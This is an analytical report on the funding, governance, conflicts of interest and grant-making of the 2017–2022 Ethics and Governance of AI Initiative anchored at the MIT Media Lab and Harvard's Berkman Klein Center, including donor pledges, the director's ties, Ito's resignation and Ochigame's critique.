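# The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative: who paid, who decided, and how MIT and Harvard divided the work

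## The donors and what each contributed

The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative was a philanthropic fund and research programme on the social effects of artificial intelligence. Five donors launched it in January 2017 with pledges of $27 million, and it ran until 2022. Its two anchor institutions, which received annual grants and helped govern the money, were the MIT Media Lab, known for interdisciplinary research, and Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society (Berkman Klein), which studies digital networks and the rules that govern them. Other universities, newsrooms, advocacy groups and small technology companies also received grants. In this report, "the Initiative" means the whole programme, and "the Fund" means the donors' pooled money, formally named the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund.

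Knight Foundation's *AI Fund FAQ*, from early 2017, describes the Fund's goal as paying for work in any country that would help AI develop ethically and for the public's benefit, mainly through applied research and teaching. The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative later promised on its application page to steer automation and machine learning towards "fairness, human autonomy, and justice".

The fullest public account of the programme is a May 2022 evaluation by Etulain, Barry and Horváth for the research firm Caribou Digital. They trace the idea to 2016 and list the events of that year that made it seem pressing: the first fatal crash of a car on autopilot, ProPublica's report of racial bias in law enforcement software, and the spread of misinformation on social media around the Brexit vote and the US presidential election. Martin Tisné of Luminate, an organisation in the Omidyar group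 of philanthropies, remembered "a very rapidly moving field that hadn't taken shape at all".

In September 2016 Facebook, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft and Google formed the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit meant to study the technology's effects and recommend good practice. The Knight Foundation argued that basing a programme at two universities would bring in voices that "might not be possible with industry-driven or other efforts". In interviews in 2021 and 2022, several people who ran the Initiative or took its grants told Etulain and colleagues that they had meant it from the start as a counterweight to industry. These are recollections, but the Knight page shows that the contrast with industry was already part of the case for the Fund in 2017.

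The commentary *As Concern Grows, Another Philanthropy-Backed AI Watchdog Launches* (2017) compared the new Fund with similar efforts. Elon Musk had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015. The Leverhulme Trust, a British research funder, had given $12 million to a centre at Cambridge, and the Open Philanthropy Project had given $5.5 million to one led from Berkeley. The commentary described the $27 million Fund as the largest known pool of money for public-interest work of this kind. It also noted that much of the money for overseeing the technology industry came from people who had made their fortunes in it.

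### The five pledges

Omidyar Network (2017) listed all five contributions in the launch announcement of 10 January 2017. The table compares them with the amounts in the Caribou evaluation five years later.

| Donor | Pledge, January 2017 | Share of $27 million (rounded) | Amount in the Caribou evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reid Hoffman | $10 million | 37.0% | $10 million |
| Omidyar Network | $10 million | 37.0% | $10 million, credited to Luminate |
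| Knight Foundation | $5 million | 18.5% | $5 million |
| William and Flora Hewlett Foundation | $1 million | 3.7% | $1 million |
| Jim Pallotta | $1 million | 3.7% | not listed |
| Total | $27 million | 100% | $26 million |

Hoffman co-founded the professional network LinkedIn and was a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock Partners. In the announcement, he said it was urgent to make AI benefit society and worried that the data and code behind automated decisions "can be largely invisible". His ties to the industry were recent and close. GeekWire reported on the day of the launch that he had chaired LinkedIn until Microsoft completed its $26 billion purchase of the company the month before. Microsoft was one of the five companies behind the Partnership on AI. Johnson (2017) also reported, in *LinkedIn and eBay Founders Launch $27 Million Fund to Tackle AI Ethics*, that Hoffman had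 joined Musk, Peter Thiel and others in December 2015 to create OpenAI, then a nonprofit research company.

Omidyar Network is a philanthropic investment firm that eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam set up in 2004. It makes grants and invests in companies. Johnson mentions one AI investment, in Koko, a firm that used deep learning to make digital assistants more empathetic. Omidyar's stated reason for joining was to have designers consider ethics, accountability and governance "from the earliest stages of design".

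The John S. and James L. Knight Foundation funds journalism, the arts, and projects in the cities where the Knight brothers once published newspapers. Its president, Alberto Ibargüen, reasoned that algorithms carry the values of the people who write them. The foundation therefore wanted to influence those values early and to have the interests of affected communities considered in how AI is governed.

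The announcement does not say why the two smallest donors, Pallotta and the Hewlett Foundation, contributed. It identifies Pallotta, an investor, only as founder of the Raptor Group. The Hewlett Foundation described its purpose in its grant record, which stresses a "shared understanding" of AI's ethical and social effects and better links between computing, law, the humanities and the social sciences.

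Hoffman and Omidyar Network together pledged $20 million, or 74% of the total. Most of the money promised to a programme conceived as a counterweight to the technology industry thus came from the fortunes of two technology founders. The 2017 commentary raised no serious objection to this. It argued that the mix of technology money and established foundations such as Knight and Hewlett made the Fund's public-interest mission more credible than that of the Partnership on AI, which companies alone had set up. That is a fair point about appearances, but it is less relevant to influence, which depends on who voted on the grants.

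### From $27 million to $26 million

The launch announcement used the word "committed", but several reports treated the pledges as money already paid. Johnson, for instance, wrote that the Knight Foundation "gave" its $5 million. The one payment with a dated public record came seven months after the launch. *The Miami Foundation*, the entry for the gift in the Hewlett Foundation's grants database, records an award of $1,000,000 on 7 August 2017, for a term of 12 months.

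Hoffman's $10 million is harder to trace. He heads a private grant-making body called the Aphorism Foundation. ProPublica's *Aphorism Foundation*, a summary of its tax returns, shows charitable disbursements of $69,824,517 in 2017, the highest of any year for which it has figures. That total could include a $10 million gift, but the summary lists only yearly totals, not recipients, so it doesn't show whether Hoffman gave the money through the foundation or when he gave it.

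Sources agree that the Omidyar contribution was $10 million but differ on who gave it. The 2017 documents and the Initiative's later application page credit Omidyar Network, while Etulain and colleagues credit Luminate, which they describe as founded by The Omidyar Group. Both names belong to the same philanthropic family, but none of these sources identifies the legal entity that paid.

The real discrepancy is Pallotta's $1 million pledge. The MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M*, which announced the first round of grants later in 2017, still names all five donors and repeats the figure of $27 million. The application page leaves out Pallotta and names only the other four. Etulain and colleagues also name four donors, and their total is $26 million, which is the original figure minus Pallotta's pledge.

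The arithmetic suggests that the evaluators did not count the pledge as money raised. These documents contain no explanation, are consistent with more than one, and do not establish whether Pallotta paid. Later press coverage adds no independent support for the lower figure. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good and Also Protect the World from Its Threats* also gives $26 million and four donors, but it draws on the May 2022 evaluation.

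The founders expected more donors to join. Omidyar Network wrote in the announcement that the Fund would grow as other funders came on board, and commentary published that month described this as very likely. But no new donor appears in the first-round announcement, on the application page or in the evaluation, and the evaluators' total leaves no room for a further contribution of any size.

### The Miami Foundation and the money not awarded

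The donors housed the Fund at The Miami Foundation, a community philanthropy for Greater Miami, instead of setting up a new charity. The foundation acted as fiscal sponsor, which is an existing charity that holds and pays out money for a project that is not a legal entity. Donors give to the sponsor, which signs the agreements with grantees and keeps the accounts. Hewlett's record, for example, lists The Miami Foundation as the recipient of its $1 million for the Fund.

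The Knight Foundation gave practical reasons for choosing The Miami Foundation. It already managed money for other organisations, including Knight, and could provide financial oversight and daily administration while the Fund's leaders concentrated on research. The Miami Foundation was not a donor, although the web page introducing Caribou's *Evaluation of the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative* calls it "one of the initiative's funders". The evaluation itself describes its role as "fiscal management" and attributes none of the $26 million to it.

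Etulain and colleagues put the total awarded at $23,325,884. That leaves $2,674,116 of the $26 million raised, a little over 10%. If Pallotta did pay, the remainder would be $3,674,116.

This money might have covered the director's pay, The Miami Foundation's administration of the Fund for about five years, and the evaluation itself. A tenth of the total would not be a surprising amount to spend on these. But the evaluators give no figure for any of them, and they do not mention a fee for the sponsor, a balance left at the end or money returned to donors. One of the four themes of their study was the Initiative's processes, including "transparency" and "efficiency", so a short statement of running costs would have been relevant. Because the Fund was not a separate legal entity, the accounts that would show how this money was used are The Miami Foundation's.

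An annex to the evaluation lists the individual grants, but they do not add up to the stated total of $23,325,884. The discrepancy comes mainly from one entry, for an online conference about media manipulation, which shows two recipients at "$400,000 each". If each recipient received $400,000, the grants add up to $23,665,987, which is $340,103 more than the stated total. If the two shared a single $400,000, the sum is $23,265,987, which is $59,897 less than the total. The second reading is more likely, because the evaluation elsewhere names the University of Utah as the maker of a funded product, but the annex lists no grant to it. A grant to Utah of about $60,000 would account for the difference. On either reading, between $2.3 million and $2.7 million of the $26 million did not go out as grants.

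### How the Caribou evaluation was made

Much of what is known about the Initiative comes from this one evaluation, so it matters who commissioned it and supplied its evidence. The Miami Foundation, which had managed the money, hired Caribou Digital in August 2021, as the funding was running out, to review what the money had achieved. The foundation also supplied the evidence: more than 200 documents, including the anchor institutions' proposal and grant agreements, and the grantees' proposals, financial papers and progress reports. The evaluation acknowledges help throughout from staff at both The Miami Foundation and the Knight Foundation, and states that the views in it are the authors' own.

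The team conducted interviews by video call between October 2021 and February 2022. It sought 37 and completed 30: 25 with grantees, three with the anchor institutions and two with outside organisations that knew the Initiative. This count has no category for donors. The team quotes only one donor representative, Tisné of Luminate, and its passage on what "the funders recalled" about 2016 rests on that interview alone. In November and December 2021 the team also sent a written survey to 37 of the 39 grantees. Only eight (22%) replied, even after two reminders.

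The Initiative had also never written down a theory of change, evaluators' term for an account of how a programme's activities should lead to its intended results. Etulain and colleagues had to reconstruct one afterwards and judge the Initiative against it.

These conditions weaken the findings on impact most. The finding that one in four grantees linked their work to changes in policy or company practice is based largely on what those grantees reported to their funder or told the interviewers. The evaluators acknowledge that most of their examples of influence on policy discussions were "offered or inferred, rather than explicitly measured". Their commissioned evaluation also includes criticism. They found that seven grantees, with $1,367,188 between them, reported no effect beyond their immediate outputs, and that the Initiative should have done more to fund work outside the United States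 and outside universities.

The evaluation is stronger on money, though more so for the awards than for the donors' contributions. The team had grant agreements and financial papers for the awards, and its totals are consistent apart from the small mismatch in the annex. The evaluation cites no source for what each donor gave. Its figures match the January 2017 pledges for four of the five donors, but a donor's own grant record confirms the amount only for Hewlett.

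## The people and bodies that made the decisions

The founders gave the power to make awards to a five-member governing board, according to Omidyar Network's launch announcement, *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017). The members were Hoffman, Omidyar Network, the Knight Foundation, the MIT Media Lab and Berkman Klein. These were the three largest donors and the two institutions that were about to become the largest grantees. The announcement does not name the two smallest donors, the Hewlett Foundation and Pallotta, as members.

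The Knight Foundation then published a list of eight "principals" of the Fund. Ibargüen, Hoffman and Pierre Omidyar represented donors. Four others worked for the anchor institutions, which the Fund would pay. Joichi (Joi) Ito was director of the Media Lab, and Tenzin Priyadarshi ran its Ethics Initiative. Urs Gasser was Berkman Klein's executive director, and Jonathan Zittrain was its faculty chair. The eighth principal was Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Maryland.

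Citron was the only principal from outside the donors and the anchor institutions, though she had some ties to the donors and the industry. *Honors & Awards*, an undated list on her website, includes a $75,000 Knight Foundation grant for a project on sexual-privacy law and an advisory role at Twitter from 2009 to 2022. It also describes her as "Principals Group and Board Member, Harvard-MIT AI Fund". The wording suggests that the principals and the governing board overlapped, and they may have been one group under two names.

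The Knight Foundation promised to widen the group of principals and to work with an advisory board of experts, who would help find research areas and grantees, and recruit fellows. No later list of principals appears to be public. The "About" page of the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative lists no board or committee members.

### The Steering Committee and the director

Etulain and colleagues describe a different body, a Steering Committee that began work in October 2017. Its 18 members, six of whom could vote, were to advise on processes and the choice of grantees. Etulain and colleagues do not mention the governing board in their account of how the Initiative selected projects, so it is unclear whether the committee replaced the board or reported to it. The 12 non-voting members may have been the advisory board that Knight had promised.

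The names of the six voting members do not appear to be public, and neither does any rule requiring members to step aside when their own institution's grant came up. The six may have been the five members of the original board plus either Citron or the Hewlett Foundation, but both possibilities are guesses based only on the number.

The committee hired Tim Hwang as director to coordinate project selection with the two anchor institutions and oversee all the grants. Hwang had been Google's global public policy lead on AI, according to a biography from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre where he later worked. In a late 2017 interview with VentureBeat, he dated that work to 2014 to 2016. He had explained the technology to regulators and civil society groups and helped Google form positions on questions such as what fairness in automated systems should mean. At the Fund, he said, his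 work ranged from paperwork to strategy, including how the grants to other organisations should connect with the work at Harvard and MIT.

### Who approved the first awards

The Fund announced its first awards before the Steering Committee existed. TechCrunch (2017) reported on the awards on 11 July, and the evaluation cites dated documents from the same year.

| Date in 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 January | Launch of the Fund, with a governing board to distribute awards |
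| 12 April | Joint proposal from Berkman Klein and the Media Lab |
| 1 June | Their covering memo to the Fund's principals |
| By 11 July | Announcement of the first awards |
| 18 September | Berkman Klein's first-year grant agreement |
| October | Start of the Steering Committee |

In the first round, the Fund awarded $7.6 million to nine organisations, including $5.9 million to the two anchor institutions, according to the MIT Media Lab. Etulain and colleagues count nine grants in all of 2017. If these are the same nine, the Steering Committee chose none of the first year's grantees. By then the Fund had committed about a third of the money it would ever award.

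The governing board or the principals most likely approved this round. The launch announcement gave the board that job, and the anchor institutions addressed their memo to the principals. This is an inference from dates and titles, since no minutes or record of a vote appear to be public. If it is right, four of the eight people who received the memo worked for the two institutions that sent it. Those four may have left the decision to the others, but there is no public evidence either way.

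In its own launch statement, the Berkman Klein Center said it would "take a lead" in research and work "in partnership with the Fund". It did not describe itself as a decision-maker or mention a seat on the board. The center acknowledges its double role more openly on its later page about the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, where it claims a "key strategic and advisory role" as well as research of its own.

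### Overlapping roles

Ito was a principal of the Fund, ran one of its main grantees, and was a trustee of the Knight Foundation, one of its donors. The Miami Herald reported his resignation as a trustee in September 2019, but not when he had joined, so he may not have been a trustee when the Fund made its first awards.

Hoffman kept ties to industry after he sold LinkedIn. The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019) identifies him as a member of Microsoft's board. He therefore had duties to Microsoft's shareholders while helping to govern a fund whose leaders later called it a counterweight to the industry.

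Hwang had links to several grantees. A profile in the Oxford Internet Institute's *IRL Podcast* (2018) lists past work with the Mozilla Foundation, Knight and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. VentureBeat adds Data & Society, a research organisation in New York. Hwang was also a visiting associate at the Oxford Internet Institute in 2018. Together, the Mozilla Foundation, the EFF, Data & Society and the Oxford Internet Institute received $1,050,000. The Initiative found its network grants through the contacts of its director and the anchor institutions, so such ties were normal. They do not show favouritism, but they made a rule on recusal more necessary.

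Hwang also became a grantee. The evaluation's annex lists him alongside the University of Texas at Austin as a recipient of money for COGSEC, a 2021 online conference that taught people how to investigate media manipulation and drew 874 attendees. The entry does not make clear whether he received $400,000 or a share of it. Etulain and colleagues call him the previous director but do not say whether he had left the post when the Fund made the award, or who approved it.

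### The case for the design and the case against it

Etulain and colleagues report that the founders wanted the selection process to reflect a "Silicon Valley mindset", with quick decisions and little formality. A small group that already knew the field could act on an opportunity without waiting for a competition. The anchor institutions had expertise and working programmes, including a joint course for software developers. Hwang's years at Google also helped, because the Fund was looking for work that companies would neglect, and he knew how at least one company thought about AI policy.

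The design also kept companies out of the decisions. None of the companies behind the Partnership on AI sat on the Fund's board or gave it money. Zittrain told the evaluators that advances in AI would come from "whoever has the data or the most PhDs", and that the large companies supported more PhDs on similar topics than universities did. On that view, it made sense to give two university centres money and a say in how to use it.

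The objection is that the anchor institutions helped govern a fund that gave them 62% of the money it awarded. The donors had announced a fund for a whole field, and other organisations were competing with the anchors for its money without a say in how it was governed. If the donors had instead given grants directly to MIT and Harvard, nobody would have expected the two universities to rule on their own funding.

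Recusal would have helped only in part. The two institutions applied jointly, so neither could have judged the other's share impartially. If all four of their principals had stepped aside, Ibargüen, Hoffman, Omidyar and Citron would have made the decision. The academics' seats therefore diluted the donors' power but created a conflict of interest, and removing that conflict would have given more power to the two technology founders. More outside members with votes would have eased both problems. Knight had promised to widen the group of principals, but without information about the six voting members, it is impossible to tell whether the Initiative kept that promise.

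### Ito's resignation

Ito left MIT over his dealings with Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Director of MIT Media Lab resigns after outcry* says Ito acknowledged taking $525,000 of Epstein's money for the lab and $1.2 million for his personal investment funds. The New Yorker then reported on 6 September 2019 that Epstein had given the lab more than it had disclosed, and that the lab had concealed his gifts because MIT had disqualified him as a donor.

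Ito resigned the next day as director, professor and employee, according to his letter, which WBUR reported in *Director Of MIT Media Lab Resigns Over Financial Ties To Jeffrey Epstein* (2019). PBS reported that he also resigned from the boards of the Knight Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation and The New York Times Company. He therefore lost his formal links to the Knight Foundation, a donor to the Fund, and the Media Lab, an anchor institution, at almost the same time. Epstein was not among the Fund's five named donors.

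Grens reported in *Researchers Quit MIT’s Media Lab over Jeffrey Epstein Money* that two scholars had also resigned from the lab over the donations. One was J. Nathan Matias, who led CivilServant, a project on online behaviour that received $275,000 from the Fund and later moved to Cornell University.

An executive committee took interim charge of the lab, according to MIT News' *Leadership transition announced for MIT Media Lab*. In MIT Media Lab's *Next steps for the Media Lab*, the committee's chair told staff that Deb Roy would oversee operations and communications as executive director. Neither MIT nor the Initiative appears to have announced who took over Ito's role in the Fund. If the role came with the lab's directorship, it may have passed to Roy or the committee. The lab had less at stake by then, because its annual grants covered only 2017 and 2018.

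### Ochigame's criticism

Rodrigo Ochigame worked for 14 months as a graduate student researcher in Ito's AI ethics group and left in August 2019, after Ito's first apology over Epstein. That December, Ochigame argued in The Intercept that research on "ethical AI" had served an effort by technology companies to avoid binding law.

Ochigame described three ways a government can treat a controversial technology: leave it to voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that cost companies little, or restrict or ban its use. Ochigame wrote that companies favour the first two, and that academic work on "fairness" and "bias" makes that position respectable. The main example was facial recognition. San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville passed bans in 2019, while Microsoft lobbied for milder laws that would require tests for bias.

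Ochigame's first-hand evidence mainly concerns the Partnership on AI, to which the Media Lab belonged. In November 2018 the Partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement on a California bill that expanded the use of risk scores in deciding whom to jail before trial. Research at the lab had led Ochigame and several colleagues to oppose such scores altogether, but the Partnership's draft set out minimum requirements for using them. The researchers urged Ito to leave the Partnership. Ito accepted much of the criticism and wrote to a hedge fund executive that the Partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say", but the lab remained a member.

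In January 2019 Ochigame also attended a meeting at which Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, the Partnership's founding co-chair, discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing". Both claimed to have started with better intentions. This part of the account is well supported, since Ochigame was at the meeting and quotes the emails. Access Now, a digital rights group and a grantee of the Fund, provides some outside support. It quit the Partnership in 2020, saying it had not found that membership changed the companies' attitudes.

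The case against the Fund itself is mostly inference. Ochigame points to Hwang's past at Google, to a conference on fairness that the Fund sponsored alongside Google, Facebook and Microsoft, and to companies that cited research the Fund had supported. These facts show contact and shared interests, but not that a company influenced an award, and Ochigame describes no such case. Ochigame also asserts that most well-funded work on ethical AI suited the industry's agenda, but gives no count. Companies could have picked out the research that suited them.

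The article is also confusing about the donors. Ochigame wrote that the Fund was "supported largely by the Knight Foundation", but said in the same sentence that most of the money came from Omidyar and Hoffman. The second statement is correct, as Knight pledged less than a fifth. Ochigame had cited the Fund's backing as a reason Ito could break with the Partnership. So Ochigame once thought the Fund's money gave Ito independence that he failed to use, which is a different complaint from saying that the money served the companies.

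Ito and Suleyman did not respond to requests for comment, and the article includes no comment from Berkman Klein or the donors. It discloses that Omidyar funds The Intercept, which would, if anything, have given the outlet a reason to go easy on the Fund. Berkman Klein and the donors do not appear to have answered the criticism publicly since. *Economies of Virtue*, an academic collection by Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues, later reprinted the article but added no evidence about the Fund.

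Some of the Initiative's grants fit the argument, but others supported work that a fund meant to protect companies from binding law would be unlikely to pay for. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts used its grant to hire a lawyer for a campaign that helped win at least seven local bans on face surveillance, the kind of law that Ochigame said companies opposed. EFF supported court challenges to the use of software in criminal cases. The evaluation's list of publications produced under the Initiative also includes a statement by researchers that pretrial risk scores have serious technical flaws.

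Other results are closer to what Ochigame described. Amazon took a test for bias from the Oxford Internet Institute's research and built it into one of its products. Berkman Klein advised the experts who worked on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's AI principles, which 42 countries adopted but which are not legally binding. Such work can be worthwhile and still leave companies free to sell the technology.

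The grants to the ACLU of Massachusetts and EFF came to about 3% of the money awarded. They refute the claim that the Fund shut out calls for legal limits, but they are too small to show where most of its effort went. Finding that out would require sorting all the funded work by the kind of regulation it supported, which neither Ochigame nor the evaluators did.

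## How grants and priorities were chosen

The Fund's initial questions were broad enough to cover almost any project on AI and society. In January 2017 Omidyar Network listed five that the money "might address": how to explain a complex field to the public, how to build moral values into a technology's design, which controls would make AI fair and accountable, how to protect the public interest while leaving engineers and entrepreneurs free to innovate and profit, and how to involve more kinds of people.

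Six months later, on 10 July, Omidyar Network (2017) announced the first grants and named a shorter list of three core areas to start with: autonomous vehicles, criminal and social justice, and the quality of media and information. No public document explains why the Fund chose these areas. One likely influence is work already under way at the anchor institutions. The Media Lab's Moral Machine, a website that asks people whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, had collected 2.5 million responses by the time the Knight Foundation described it in early 2017.

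The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative later widened two of the three areas on its website. Criminal justice became "AI and Justice", which included automated systems anywhere in public administration. Autonomous vehicles became "Autonomy and Interaction", which covered the moral intuitions people bring to machines and how designers might build those intuitions in, with vehicles as just one example. Information quality kept its name and included questions about disinformation and how online platforms and the public could share in governing what people see.

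The grants beyond the anchor institutions were spread unevenly across these priorities. Based on the project descriptions in the Caribou evaluation, about $3.6 million went to work on news, misinformation and behaviour on social platforms, and about $1.2 million to work on criminal justice and face surveillance. None of the descriptions mentions vehicles, so only the anchors seem to have worked on that subject. Roughly $4 million went to projects that spanned the three areas or fell outside them, such as research on Chinese technology policy and on the law of armed conflict. These totals are approximate because many projects covered more than one subject.

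### Three routes to a grant

The Initiative made awards in three ways, and they differed most in who could ask for money.

| Route | Who could propose | Who selected | Awards | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual grants | The two anchor institutions | Probably the governing board or principals in 2017; the Steering Committee advised from October 2017 | 5 | $14,482,436 | 62% |
| Network grants | Organisations known to the director or the anchors | The director, in coordination with the anchors; the Steering Committee advised | 29 | $8,093,448 | 35% |
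| Challenge grants | Anyone | The Initiative, with help from outside reviewers and Knight staff | 7 | $750,000 | 3% |

The annual grants supported new and existing projects at the two anchor institutions. Berkman Klein received three, for 2017 to 2019, and the Media Lab received two, for 2017 and 2018. The five grants averaged about $2.9 million, ten times the average network grant.

The network grants best show the "Silicon Valley mindset" that the founders wanted. According to Etulain and colleagues, the aim was to act fast on opportunities that the director and the anchors already knew about. Grantees wrote proposals, which the evaluators later read, but no application form, deadline or list of criteria for these grants appears to be public. An organisation outside those circles had no obvious way to seek a grant. The Knight Foundation said in its 2017 FAQ that the Fund was not planning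 an open call, although it welcomed discussions with anyone doing relevant research. It expected the first year to be "experimental and iterative". Some of the evaluators' interviewees likened the grants to a series of bets on different ways of dealing with AI's ethical problems.

The Initiative made nine grants in 2017, 15 in 2018 and 14 in 2019. If each anchor received one award for each year of its funding, 13 of the 2018 grants went to organisations found through contacts. By 2019 the Initiative had 32 projects running at once.

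### The first round, July 2017

The first round of grants came before the Steering Committee existed. The Fund announced it less than three months after the anchors submitted their joint proposal. The anchors received $5.9 million of the $7.6 million, or 78%, and seven other organisations shared $1.7 million. The announcement doesn't give individual amounts for the seven, so the table uses the evaluation's figures for what each received over the life of the Initiative.

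| Organisation | Purpose announced in July 2017 | Total received |
|---|---|---|
| AI Now, New York | Research on AI in critical infrastructure, especially bias, data collection and healthcare | $662,000 |
| ITS Rio, Brazil | Projects on AI in Latin America, and a symposium on AI and inclusion with Berkman Klein | $280,021 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, UK | Legal and technical work on interpretability: whether people can understand how a system reaches its results | $252,291 |
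| Access Now, Brussels | Guidelines and public education on the EU's new data protection law | $200,000 |
| Data & Society, New York | Field studies of the human labour behind "intelligent" systems | $200,000 |
| FAT ML, international | A research conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning | $166,714 |
| Digital Asia Hub, Hong Kong | Workshops and case studies on AI in Asia | $100,000 |

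These totals add up to about $1.86 million, so at least one of the seven received more money after the first round.

Ibargüen described the round as focused on media, criminal justice and autonomous vehicles, but none of the seven grants had a stated purpose mainly about any of them. Those core areas better describe what the anchor institutions planned to do. Gasser said the other grants were meant to bring "diverse perspectives and voices" into a wider conversation. The recipients were at least geographically diverse, since the announcement placed four of the seven outside the United States.

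### The open call on AI and the news

In August 2018 the Initiative changed its approach and announced a public competition. Hwang wrote in its announcement, *AI Initiative Announcing $750,000 Challenge on News and Information Quality*, that a handful of private companies drove most technology development in this area, and that the call should widen the range of "ideas, tools and communities" able to respond. The call ran from 12 September to 12 October 2018, and the awards followed in March 2019.

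Applicants had to address one of four problems. The brief, which the research site MediaWell reproduced, asked for ways to make online platforms more transparent, counter AI-made propaganda, help journalists explain AI, and redesign news platforms for the public good. The brief suggested draft legislation as one possible answer to the first problem, but winners could not spend the money contacting legislators about a specific bill, a limit the Initiative attributed to US tax rules.

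The rules in the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative's *AI and the News Open Challenge* (2018) were generous about who could enter. People of any age and from any country could apply, as could companies, provided they wrote in English. The Initiative would not pay universities' overheads, and winners generally had to release their software as open source. It judged first-stage entries on five points:

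- the strength of the idea
- its potential to make progress on one of the four problems
- whether others could replicate it
- the freshness of the approach
- the applicant's ability to carry it out

Applicants who passed this stage submitted a detailed budget. The six criteria for the final round were relevance, impact, capacity, scalability, innovation and technical feasibility, according to the UNC Hussman School of Journalism and Media's *UNC Hussman team a semi-finalist in international 'AI and the News' challenge*.

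The AI and the News Open Challenge drew 520 applicants, according to the University of Utah, which had a team in the competition. Half of the applications came from outside the United States, according to the Initiative's *Meet the 66 finalists in the AI and the News Open Challenge* (2018). Seven won, or about one in 74. The Initiative's *Announcing the Winners of the AI and the News Open Challenge* describes their projects, and the evaluation gives the award amounts. Poynter (2019) reported the same amounts for Tattle, Rochester and Chequeado.

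| Winner | Award | Project |
|---|---|---|
| MuckRock Foundation | $150,000 | Machine learning tools for sorting large releases of government documents |
| Seattle Times | $125,000 | A year of reporting on automation and work |
| Craig Newmark Graduate School of Journalism, City University of New York (CUNY) | $100,000 | Training for community journalists to investigate AI systems that affect immigrants and low-income communities |
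| Legal Robot | $100,000 | A tool for extracting data from government contracts |
| Rochester Institute of Technology | $100,000 | Detection of faked video and audio |
| Tattle Civic Technologies, India | $100,000 | Tools for checking claims that spread on WhatsApp |
| Chequeado, Argentina | $75,000 | Investigative reporting on algorithms in Latin America |

Hwang later told the evaluators that these grants tended to be "smaller, more experimental, not necessarily associated with established organizations". That description fits the Seattle Times and the two universities less well than it fits Tattle, whose co-founder said the grant had turned an open-source project into an organisation and let the team quit their jobs.

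The Initiative made the final decisions, but it thanked 48 people for reviewing applications. They included journalists, academics, staff of both anchors, and employees of Google, Apple, Microsoft and DeepMind. People from the industry therefore had some part in the selection, although no company had a seat on the Fund's board. One reviewer worked at the Seattle Times, and others came from organisations that reached the final 66 and lost, such as the Associated Press. The Initiative did not publish who read which application, or any recusal rule, so the overlap does not show that any reviewer judged their own employer's application.

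The Initiative did not publish scores or reasons either. At least six other finalists, including the BBC and the University of California, Berkeley, had proposed ways to detect or label faked audio or video, and nothing explains why Rochester's project won. Even so, outsiders can learn far more about how it awarded this $750,000 than about the other $22.6 million.

The open call also reached different organisations. It accounted for only 3% of the money, but for two of the three media outlets and three of the four technology companies that the Initiative funded. Universities received 27% of the challenge money, while academic institutions received 80% of all awards. This is partly because a competition about news attracts newsrooms, but that does not explain why two of the seven winners were in Argentina and India.

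### How concentrated the awards were

The anchors' 62% understates how much money went to their two universities. Five other Harvard programmes received grants as well:

- the Shorenstein Center, which studies media and politics: $700,000
- the Program on International Law and Armed Conflict: $280,685
- the engineering school: $135,000
- the Edmond J. Safra Center for Ethics: $120,000
- the Assembly Accelerator, which gave seed money to projects from a fellowship that the anchors ran jointly: $60,000

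Together these come to $1,295,685, or 16% of the money in the network grants. They raise Harvard's share of all awards to about 41% and the combined share of Harvard and MIT to about 68%.

Three other network grants went to groups with ties to the anchors. The Data Nutrition Project, which received $230,000 to develop labels for datasets, began in the Assembly programme. Berkman Klein had incubated Digital Asia Hub, and the head of CivilServant was a scholar at the Media Lab. Counting these three, nearly a quarter of the network money went to other parts of Harvard or to groups with ties to the anchors. Choosing grantees through contacts makes that result likely even if everyone acts in good faith. The practical advantage of this method is that the people choosing have seen the grantees work.

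Some organisations with no such tie did receive substantial grants. The Markup, a new outlet for data-driven reporting on technology, received $750,000, as much as all seven challenge winners combined. AI Now, at New York University, received $662,000 and the ACLU of Massachusetts $500,000. But together the three received $1.9 million over the whole Initiative, less than Berkman Klein received in an average year.

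The Markup used its grant to hire staff and seek other donors, and had raised $25 million by the end of the grant period in April 2019. It is unclear how much of that the Initiative's money helped to attract, but the case suggests that a fairly modest grant can help a new organisation a great deal.

Etulain and colleagues count six of the 39 grantees (15%) as outside the United States, two each in South America, the United Kingdom and Asia. Those six received about $1.2 million, or only 5% of the total funding. Including the University of Regina in Canada, Access Now and a third British centre would raise that share to only about 8%. The evaluators judged this too little for a programme with international ambitions.

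### The conference grant

The evaluation's annex does not make clear whether the University of Texas at Austin and Hwang each received $400,000 or shared that sum for COGSEC, the 2021 conference on media manipulation.

The total for network grants suggests a shared payment. Subtracting the other 27 listed network grants, which add up to $7,633,551, leaves $459,897. That is enough for one payment of $400,000 and the unlisted grant of about $60,000 that the University of Utah may have received. The counts also fit, since one conference grant and one Utah grant would bring the network awards to exactly 29, and Utah would be the 39th grantee.

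This is still an inference, and only the grant agreements could settle it. The Utah team among the challenge finalists proposed a different project, on guidelines for AI in newsrooms, and did not win, so its place there does not explain the missing money. Nothing in the evaluation suggests that the conference grant was improper. The evaluators do not record how the two recipients divided the work.

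### Speed and its price

The case for choosing grantees quickly was strongest in 2017, because the EU's data protection law was due to take effect in May 2018 and both Access Now and the Leverhulme Centre received money to work on it. The later open call took six months from opening to awards, so a similar call opened in July 2017 would have led to grants only about four months before the law took effect. An open call also takes up the time of applicants who receive nothing, and there were 513 of them in 2018.

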